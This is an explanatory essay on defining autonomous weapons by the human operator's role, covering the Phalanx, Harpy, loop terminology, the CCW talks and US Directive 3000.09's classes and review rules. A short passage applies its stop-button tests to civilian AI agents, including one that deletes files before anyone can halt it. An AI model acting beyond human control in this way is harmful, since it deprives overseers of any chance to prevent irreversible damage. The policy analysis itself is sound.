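# Human Intervention as the Test of Autonomy in Weapons and AI Agents

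## Weapons, activation and the human operator

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further human input. The United States has had a formal policy on such weapons since 2012, and diplomats have discussed international rules for them since 2014. In both the policy and the talks, weapons are classified mainly by what the human operator has to do, or is able to do, once the weapon is running, and much less by how advanced the technology is.

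US Navy ships have carried a working example since 1980, the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun designed to shoot down missiles that get past a ship's other defences. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, the gun searches the sky, identifies threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), no other close-in weapon in service can do all of this by itself. An older fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire among the gun's automatic functions. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about 21 seconds.

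Switching the gun to automatic is its *activation*, the human act after which a system can carry out its task without further input. *Target selection* means identifying the individual target or specific group of targets that the weapon will attack. Here the gun's computer does this. *Engagement* is the use of force against a selected target, in this case the burst of fire. The sailor activated the gun but never picked out a missile, and may not have known that one was coming. Operators of autonomous weapons in general may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

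### The targeting sequence

US military doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting that something is there, for example as a radar return low over the water. Fixing means establishing where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack it, whether the rules allow it, and which weapon to use. Engaging is the attack itself, and assessing means checking the result to see whether another attack is needed.

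Machines took over parts of the targeting process long ago, and not in order. Radar sets were finding and tracking aircraft in the Second World War. A homing missile does much of the engaging, since it steers itself after launch towards a target that a person chose. The Phalanx performs every step, including the decision, but it decides only in the narrow sense of comparing what its sensors pick up with criteria that people set beforehand, and no one weighs the particular case.

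Nearly every modern weapon therefore automates some of the kill chain. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether the machine selects and engages targets, not on how much is automated. Gregory Allen made this point in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. A Pentagon official had said that he wanted future hypersonic missiles to use autonomy and AI to improve the way they fly. Such improvements have no bearing on whether a missile counts as autonomous under US policy, because a missile can steer itself to a target that a person chose.

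### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator's place in this sequence in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it attacks without supervision. The first two differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, since the weapon still fires with a human on the loop but not with a human in it.

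The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the official American categories: semi-autonomous for "in the loop", operator-supervised for "on the loop", and fully autonomous for "out of the loop". The match is loose because the American scheme treats an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, while "on the loop" sounds like a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous.

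A single machine can also move between these positions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission without help. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final decision, which puts the human in the loop. The Phalanx also has some of this flexibility. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer version that let operators view and identify a target before the gun engages. The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, is at the far end of the range. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets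 where jamming has cut off all radio control.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people, some of them senior officers, believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar two months later about lethal force against people. Allen's CSIS commentary says that both were wrong, and that department policy contained neither such a requirement nor the phrase "human in the loop". The policy even expressly exempted some counter-drone uses from its additional review.

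The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains no such requirement either. It obliges designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A sailor who switches on a Phalanx because a missile attack is likely may well meet that standard.

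Other official documents have since used the loop vocabulary, but only as description. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces pick targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a report by Bloomberg, which had reviewed the unpublished text. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and discusses future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. That is roughly a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true, but the official was describing a practice, which the department could drop without amending its policy on autonomous weapons.

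### Why the rules look at the operator and not the technology

A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from around the early 1990s, circles over an area for up to nine hours and waits for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it flies into the source. Its maker openly calls it an autonomous weapon. A definition based on machine learning could exclude the Harpy and include an ordinary piloted aircraft with a well-trained sensor. Asking what the operator does instead classifies the Harpy as autonomous and the piloted aircraft as not autonomous, as most people would expect.

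Words for technology also change meaning over time. Allen notes that people often called the chess computer Deep Blue "AI" in 1997, while its stronger successors are now just called software. Russian arms makers use "AI" for robotic systems whether or not the systems learn from data. In 2022 the Pentagon had no formal definition of an "AI-enabled" system. If officials had based the 2012 policy on what "AI" meant that year, they would probably have had to rewrite it several times by now.

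Laws and orders bind people, and somebody has to answer for an attack that goes wrong. The draft that states discussed in Geneva in March 2026 recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. *Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed this point. Under the new American targeting doctrine, commanders are likewise responsible whatever automated tools they use. Someone is therefore answerable whichever category a weapon falls into, but the operator's role determines which decision to examine. Investigators can ask whether a person's choice of target was sound, but if the machine selected the target, they have to examine the decision to activate the weapon in that place and at that time, and what the person knew then about how it would behave.

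This way of sorting has a drawback. An engineer can take a captured drone apart and learn what it can do, but that may not reveal what its operator did during the attack. The best-known example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The two accounts concern the same hardware but differ over what a person did, which is hard to establish from the outside.

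### The two sets of rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is an internal US military policy that binds only the American armed services and defence agencies. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, which made the United States the first country with a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023. The directive defines autonomous weapons by whether they need an operator after activation. It requires some of them to go through a special review by senior officials, but it does not ban them. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version was publicly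 known by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols for types such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the work in 2017. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that the convention's 128 parties agreed on the basic elements of a definition on 4 September 2026. Like the Americans, they had been working from a draft about what a weapon can do without human intervention. The agreed elements are not yet law, and they may never be, because the parties decide by consensus and any one government can block a decision. In October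 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. A month later the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result will be binding.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Autonomous weapons already fall under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva. *Distinction* requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and moment, and calling off an attack when it becomes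 clear that something is wrong.

These duties change when a machine selects the targets, as the Phalanx does. Distinction depends on whether the gun can tell a missile from an airliner, and whether any airliner is likely to come near. For proportionality, the captain must consider where stray rounds will land, which matters little in mid-ocean and a good deal in a harbour. Precautions include deciding when to leave the gun in automatic at all. A person can make most of these judgements before activation, and they are fairly easy at sea against missiles. Calling off an attack, however, can only happen after activation, and it requires a person or system that notices the mistake in time.

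People disagree about how far such judgements can be made in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes this law, has warned that users of autonomous weapons have trouble predicting and limiting their effects, which makes the rules protecting civilians harder to follow. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The two positions are partly compatible, because a weapon could hit its targets more reliably than a person would and still occasionally select a target that no one foresaw.

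Asking whether a human operator can intervene works well for a ship's gun, which has a single switch, a narrow class of targets and a crew nearby. Armed forces are now moving away from those conditions. The American targeting doctrine of 2026 suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and at such speeds an operator who is authorized to intervene may not have time to. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in many steps, and Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Civilian AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little or no human input between them, raise the same difficulty. It is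 unclear whether the possibility of human intervention is still a useful way to sort systems when they finish before anyone can react, or when no single step looks like the one to stop.

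## Three tests behind the words "without human intervention"

A weapon that works "without human intervention" might be one that does not need a person's help, or one that no person can stop. The Phalanx in automatic mode needs nobody to pick out its targets, but a sailor can switch it off. A pilot has to choose which aircraft a homing missile will chase, but if the missile has no radio link, nobody can call it back after launch. People who disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous are often applying different tests.

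### The tests and how they relate

A system meets the *need test* if, once activated, it can select and engage a target even if nobody does anything further. Crootof (2015), a legal scholar, builds a definition on the same idea, arguing that what matters for the law of war is whether a weapon needs a positive human act before it can use lethal force against a specific target.

The *override test* is whether a human can stop the system after activation. The answer is yes if at least one human action, such as pressing a button, sending an abort signal or cutting the power, would end the operation.

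A system passes the *no-termination test* if no one can stop it after activation. Some governments have written this condition into their definitions, so very few weapons meet those definitions.

The need test concerns what happens if people do nothing, and the override test concerns what happens if they act. The result of one doesn't determine the result of the other, and weapons exist with all four combinations. The Phalanx needs no human, and its crew can stop it. The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, needs no human either, but its operator cannot stop it. A remotely piloted drone needs a human to choose the target, and that human can break off the attack. The homing missile without a link needs a human to choose its target, but no one can stop it after launch.

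Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that projectiles have been fire-and-forget since the sling and the stone, and that people have only recently been able to redirect or abort one in flight. By the no-termination test alone, a thrown rock would count as an autonomous weapon, so the definitions that use this test combine it with the need test. The combination excludes the Phalanx and anything else with a working off switch.

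A weapon that needs no human is easily confused with one that no human controls. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found this confusion in some of them. The French definition, from 2016, required a total absence of human supervision, with no link of any kind to the chain of command. Taddeo and Blanchard object that automation makes human intervention unnecessary without making human control impossible. An army might want a weapon that needs no help and still insist on a way to stop it. Under the French definition, that weapon would not be autonomous, even if it chose its targets freely.

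### What "able to stop" means

A system meets the override test if some person can stop it at some moment after activation, and the no-termination test if nobody ever can. The two tests are exact opposites only if "able to stop" means the same thing in both, and people rarely keep its meaning constant. Suppose that the override test requires the *operator* to be able to stop the system *before it does serious damage*, while the no-termination test still means that nobody can ever stop it. A gun whose crew can shut it down only after it has fired at the wrong aircraft then meets neither test, because the crew is too late for the first but can still stop the gun.

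The answer to both can also be yes for the same system. A drone may be designed with an abort command that lets its operator stop it, but nobody can use that command while jamming blocks the link.

It also matters whether people would be stopping the device or the attack. In Taddeo and Blanchard's collection, the 2018 Chinese wording describes a device that nobody can terminate once it has started, and the 2017 Dutch wording describes an attack that human intervention cannot stop once it is under way. A crew can shut down a Phalanx, so it does not meet the Chinese condition. It might meet the Dutch condition if each burst counts as an attack, because nobody can recall the rounds already in the air.

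Even if "stop" has one fixed meaning, knowing that a human can stop a weapon leaves out most of what a commander or a court would want to know. They would also want to know who can intervene, and in which of the weapon's functions. Koniar (2024), in *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov*, a Slovak philosophy paper on defining these weapons, observes that a supervised weapon in effect becomes fully autonomous if enemy fire kills its operator, even though the machine itself hasn't changed. Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous means little without naming the task, since the same machine may leave some tasks entirely to people and do others alone. An operator might be able to change a drone's route but not what it attacks.

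People may also have too little time to respond, or enough time but too little information. Some cruise missiles fly for several hours, and the people who launched one may have no current view of the target as it arrives. An abort button is of little use if they can't find out that there is a reason to press it. Stopping a system prevents its next act, but none of the tests covers harm it has already done.

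### Approving, vetoing and halting

A person can have three different powers over an attack. The power to *approve* means that the system will not attack without the person's consent. The power to *veto* means that the system will attack unless the person forbids it in time. The power to *halt* means that the person can end the operation after the system has begun to use force.

A system that needs a human to approve every target has a human in the loop and fails the need test. A supervisor who can only veto targets is on the loop. Crootof concludes that merely not using a veto can hardly count as the human act that makes a weapon semi-autonomous, and that a system with such a supervisor is an autonomous weapon.

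The override test does not distinguish a veto from a halt, even though a veto can save the first airliner and a halt can save only the second. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision. They noted that crews may not be able to step in before a wrong engagement happens, though they can stop further engagements. For many of these weapons, "a human can override it" therefore means that a human can halt it.

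C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and Israel's Iron Dome both detect a threat and recommend a response, which an operator then has seconds to approve. Under a literal reading of the need test, neither is autonomous. Crootof likes that this reading is clear and rewards armed forces for designs that require a human act. But an operator with a few seconds and a screen full of the computer's conclusions comes close to rubber-stamping the recommendation. Crootof therefore adds that a weapon is effectively autonomous if the operator lacks enough time to evaluate what the target is, its military significance and the likely side effects of hitting it. Crootof classifies C-RAM and Iron Dome, like the Phalanx, as autonomous weapons.

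A person's approval can also be narrow or broad. A pilot who fires at one aircraft has approved an attack on that aircraft. A soldier who launches a Harpy has approved attacks on hostile radars in general, within some area, without knowing which one, if any, the drone will hit. Activating an autonomous weapon is always broad approval, so knowing that a human approved the attack is of little use without knowing how specific the approval was.

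### Seven systems under the tests

The table applies the tests to seven systems. In the need column, "yes" means the system needs no human act after activation. The last column lists the powers people have over the individual target or task.

| System | Need test | Override test | No-termination test | Human powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | No (disputed) | No, unless it has a data link | Yes, unless it has a data link | Approve |
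| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes (disputed: perhaps only after the first burst) | No | Halt, sometimes veto |
| Harpy loitering munition | Yes | No, for the operator | Disputed | None |
| Naval mine | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | None, short of removing the mine |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | No, if a person chose the target first (disputed) | Yes until the link fails, then no | No until the link fails, then yes | Approve; veto until the link fails |
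| Target-recommendation program, operator approves every strike | No (disputed) | Yes | No | Approve |
| Coding agent with a stop button | Yes, if the test covers tasks other than attacks | Yes | No | Halt, sometimes veto |

The gun is the simplest of the disputed cases. Its crew is on board and can reach the hardware, so it clearly fails the no-termination test. It passes the override test only if stopping it after it has begun firing counts as an override.

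The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) explains that the Harpy's crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and that the drone aborts its attack if the radar it has matched stops emitting. People did part of the selecting in advance, when they decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compiled the drone's library of signals and set how close a match must be. The drone then finds and chooses a particular radar. This reference calls that step target selection, so the answer to the need test is yes.

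The abort feature causes a problem for the no-termination test. The Harpy's operator cannot stop it, but the enemy can, by switching off the radar. If "anyone" includes the enemy, the Harpy does not meet the test, and no government is likely to have wanted that result. A workable version would have to specify people on the attacker's side.

Homing missiles that lock on to the target before launch are easy to classify. Others are harder to classify because they fly to a point in the sky, switch on a seeker and look for anything that fits their parameters. The pilot relies on timing and position to make sure that only the intended aircraft is in view when the seeker switches on. Crootof finds these missiles hard to distinguish from autonomous weapons, which also work within limits that people set. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner against autonomous weapons whom Crootof quotes, pointed out that the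 American policy did not limit how sophisticated the seeker could be, and called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through".

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the American HARM missile from the Harpy by endurance. Both home on radars, and the HARM's sensor need not be any simpler. But the HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its user has to choose a target first, because a HARM fired without a known radar ahead of it would almost certainly be wasted. The Harpy, with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, can stay up for at least 2.7 hours and use that time to search. This is a good way to distinguish the HARM, though it depends on the missile's flight staying short. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the missile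 becomes more like the Harpy if users widen the release conditions until the seeker may take any member of a class within a search area as its target.

Experts disagree about mines because a mine clearly engages without a human, but it is doubtful that it selects anything. In Sari's account, selecting requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision between them, and a typical mine merely reacts to whatever touches or passes it. Crootof also calls an ordinary landmine automated and not autonomous, but would reclassify one that processed data to tell a child from a tank, and concedes that critics could fairly call this line arbitrary. One naval type, the encapsulated torpedo mine, already seems to cross it. When a ship passes, this mine releases a torpedo, which then tracks a target nearby. Scharre and Horowitz, who wrote when Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2,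 in service, concluded that in practice it selects and engages by itself. A navy can sweep a mine or dig it up given days, but an officer who sees a ferry heading for a simple contact mine cannot switch it off. The override and no-termination answers depend on whether stopping a mine means clearing it over days or switching it off at that moment.

When a drone loses its link in flight, the answers to the tests can change. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after the connection dropped. Their operators gave up control only for the final dive. Because a person had picked the target, the answer under the need test is no throughout, even though nobody could stop the drone at the end. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is less clear. Operators selected the final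 groups of targets on their screens, but the drones carried software that could identify and prioritise targets. If a person chooses a row of bombers and the drone chooses which bomber to hit, the answer depends on whether "target" means the row or the aircraft.

Sari does not consider a target-recommendation program a weapon, because a human always makes at least one decision between its output and any use of force. In theory, that gives it the clearest "no" in the need column. The dispute is the same as the one about Iron Dome. If the operator approves everything the program proposes, without the time or information to do otherwise, the program and the weapon together are effectively autonomous by Crootof's condition.

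A coding agent is a program that writes and runs software to reach a goal someone has set. It has no targets in the military sense, so the need test applies to it only in a general form that covers any task. Scharre and Horowitz supply that form when they define an autonomous system as a machine, hardware or software, that performs some task by itself once activated. Under that definition, the tests give the same answers for an agent with a stop button as for the ship's gun. The button also has the same limitation, because files the agent has already deleted stay deleted unless somebody kept a copy.

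### Whether autonomy belongs to the machine

Several of these disputes come from an older disagreement about what autonomy is. One view treats it as a property of the machine that depends on how sophisticated its decisions are. Koniar cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who contrasts automated systems, which follow fixed if-then rules, with autonomous ones, which estimate probabilities and so do not always behave the same way. The British defence ministry went much further and reserved the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Crootof replies that no weapon is likely to do that soon, so a British policy against such weapons constrains almost nothing. Sophistication is also a poor guide to the human's role. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster, which both work by simple switches with no one in the loop, though their risks are very different.

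Crootof also treats autonomy as a property of the machine, but bases it on the machine's capability and not its intelligence. Crootof's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a spot its owner picks or work out its own way around the room. It is autonomous even if its owner only ever uses the spot setting. Likewise, ships can run the Phalanx under the Aegis combat system, which has four modes. In the semi-automatic mode, a person controls the use of lethal force. In the "casualty" mode, which is designed for when the crew is incapacitated, the system defends the ship by itself. Crootof considers the gun autonomous in all four modes and treats how the crew uses it as a matter for regulation.

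Others judge autonomy by the weapon's mission. Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do, and insist on examining doctrine and procedures along with the seeker. Just Security similarly concludes from the Altius, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision, that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

A third answer, which Koniar discusses along with its limits, is that autonomy is a relation between a machine and the people around it. This fits the three tests best, because each mentions a human, and the death of an operator or the loss of a link can change the result without any change in the machine. Koniar adds that the relation also includes the machine's surroundings. A robot whose cameras need ordinary light is no longer autonomous, in some respects, when the lights go out. Capability still matters because it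 determines which relations are possible. An official deciding whether to buy a weapon has good reason to ask about capability, since a later commander can quickly change the weapon's mode. An investigator of a particular attack is concerned with the relation that held at the time.

### A line across a continuum

A yes-or-no test may look crude if autonomy is a relation with this many parts. Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce the Geneva expert group's 2018 conclusion that autonomy is a spectrum, that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it, and that a general threshold would be hard to set using technical criteria alone. A human may choose one target, a group of targets or a whole class, and may have a second or an hour to reconsider. A single "yes" in the need column covers both a ship's gun that fires at missiles for 20 seconds and a drone that searches for targets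 over land for hours.

Attempts to measure the spectrum have not gone well. Crootof mentions an eleven-level scale from the US Air Force's research laboratory, which rates a system separately on observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Such scales may help engineers, but they seldom match one another. Scharre and Horowitz report that a Pentagon advisory board abandoned "levels" in 2012. The United States argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that a definition based on levels or particular technical criteria could become obsolete as the field advances.

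The usual reply to the objection is that law needs a line somewhere. By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons, and Taddeo and Blanchard note that nobody can enforce such a ban without agreement on what it covers. Crootof answers that autonomy is both binary and a spectrum, because a weapon either can or cannot select and engage targets by itself, but weapons that can may differ greatly in their other abilities. Koniar is more pessimistic and holds that neither definitions based on the human-machine relation nor those based on complexity can yet support regulation. That seems too strong, since speed limits and voting ages also draw lines across continua. The need test's line at least marks an actual difference, which is whether an attack happens if everyone does nothing.

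But a designer can stay on the permitted side of that line by adding a button. Crootof's condition about time to evaluate the target would prevent this, but Crootof concedes that the time needed varies with the situation. A lawyer applying that condition can't classify a weapon by its controls alone, and has to know how many seconds the operator will have and what will be on the screen.

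## The US directive: whether the weapon needs an operator after activation

The US definition of an autonomous weapon matches the need test almost word for word. In the glossary of its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also includes operator-supervised ones, which operators can override but which need no further input to select and engage targets. The ability to override a weapon therefore does not affect whether it is autonomous, only whether it belongs to this subclass. A Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon whether or not a sailor is standing by to switch it off.

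To belong to the subclass, a weapon must be designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when it malfunctions. A gun with an off switch would presumably not qualify if its crew could stop it only after it had hit an airliner. The directive does not define "unacceptable" or give a number of seconds, and its standard concerns what the designers intended, not whether a real crew would have time to act.

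The directive does not use the no-termination test to classify weapons. It requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and its ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But neither provision changes a weapon's class or explicitly requires that an operator be able to stop an attack already under way.

### How Congress's researchers describe the classes

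In its primer, the Congressional Research Service matches the official classes to positions in, on and out of the loop. It says the directive contrasts autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones, but the directive's glossary contains no such contrast. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the directive's own wording but not by the primer's account.

The rest of the primer uses the narrower reading. It reports that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development, and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has any or is developing them. Those statements may be true of weapons that seek out targets without supervision, but they can't be true of everything the directive calls autonomous, because the Navy has used the Phalanx for decades.

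The difference could affect what Congress learns. A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A report using the directive's definition would have to include supervised guns on ships, while one using the primer's reading could leave them out and be very short.

### What the operator has to select

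The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A weapon stays in this class as long as the operator decides what to attack. It may still detect and track objects, identify them as potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

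This is possible because the glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". When software labels forty vehicles on a screen as tanks, it identifies potential targets, and the operator selects one by marking it for attack.

The two classes overlap because the directive defines autonomous weapons by their capability and semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. A missile whose seeker could pick out a tank by itself, but whose crews always choose the tank before firing, meets both definitions. The review rules settle such cases by intention, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from the extra review unless it has a mode in which people intend it to work autonomously. This is close to the view of Scharre and Horowitz, who judge a weapon by its intended mission, and far from that of Crootof, who judges it by its capability.

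The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. An operator who chooses a model has described what a target looks like without choosing particular vehicles, so the weapon has to find a match. Without this exclusion, the user of almost any weapon with a target library could claim to have selected "enemy tanks" and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

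The directive also settles, for its own purposes, the dispute over missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. It classes them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that when the seeker switches on, the area in its view, called the acquisition basket, will contain only the operator's chosen targets. The classification therefore depends on how people time and aim the launch, not on the missile's design. The directive does not set a minimum probability.

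### A missile and a column of tanks

Suppose an operator sees six enemy tanks driving along a valley road at 30 kilometres an hour and fires a missile that takes five minutes to arrive. The column will cover 2.5 kilometres in that time, so the operator aims at the stretch of road where it should be. The seeker switches on there, and the missile attacks the first tank it recognises. The missile is semi-autonomous because the operator selected a particular formation, even though the operator did not choose which of the six tanks to hit.

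If an allied army using the same model of tank is on that stretch of road, the missile may hit one of its tanks. This does not make the missile autonomous, because its class depends on what people intended. The directive calls such a strike an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

The next day nobody has seen any tanks, but the commander expects some to come through. The operator fires an identical missile, with the same seeker and software, to search the valley for any tank of that model. Because the operator has selected a type of target and not a specific group of tanks, this missile is being used as an autonomous weapon.

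A case between these two is harder. Suppose the operator saw the six tanks an hour ago, they have since scattered into the woods, and the missile is to search a square five kilometres on a side for them. The operator still means to hit those particular tanks, but the seeker cannot tell them from others of the same model. The better reading is that the missile is now autonomous, because the directive's allowance for these missiles depends on tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view, and here the tactics no longer do that. The other reading is still arguable, since the directive does not specify how high that likelihood must be.

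The directive tries to stop this kind of drift. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American operations in a region or field of warfare, must make sure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that would require senior review. This partly answers Mark Gubrud's complaint that the policy put no limit on how sophisticated a seeker could be, because using a seeker to search for a type of target triggers a review even though its sophistication alone does not. The safeguard depends on commanders noticing, possibly in the middle of a battle, that they have gone from targeting a formation to searching for a type of target.

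### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, in addition to the usual legal and acquisition reviews. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. Major programmes enter formal development at a decision called Milestone B, and smaller ones after the preliminary design review and an initial phase of reducing technical risk. The second approval comes before fielding, when the armed forces put the weapon into operational use. The same officials must agree, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

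Before development, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and that it will break off or ask for more input if it cannot. They also check that its design and intended use account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and must have demonstrated that programmers can change its software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

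Officials can use a flowchart in the directive to determine whether a weapon needs this review. They first check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon, or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. If neither is true, three more questions cover the remaining exemptions. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse, the department may not develop or field it.

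The four exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which people intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are very sudden or come in large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer.

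All the exemptions except the one for semi-autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. The override test has its main practical effect in these exemptions, because both of those for defensive weapons require supervision. A navy gun whose crew had no way to end an engagement would have to go through the full review.

The table applies the rules to some imagined uses, on the assumption that no earlier approval covers them.

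| Use | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Supervised gun that fires at people who approach a fence | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Missile fired at a tank column the operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same missile sent to search for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
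| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | No |
| Drone that attacks chosen vehicles, but looks for its own if it loses its link | Autonomous, because it has an autonomous mode | Yes |

Officials have to document a decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require the three senior reviewers to confirm it. If a military department or agency asks, the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, made up of representatives from the main Pentagon offices, can advise on whether a weapon needs review. If an armed service wrongly classes its own missile as semi-autonomous, people outside the service might not check that classification until much later, if at all.

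A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", which matters a lot for weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the review can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, in a statute that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces. The Secretary must tell them why the waiver was issued, which weapon it covers and how long it will last within 30 days of issuing it, so the weapon may already be in use when they find out.

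### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation, and even between functions of the same weapon.

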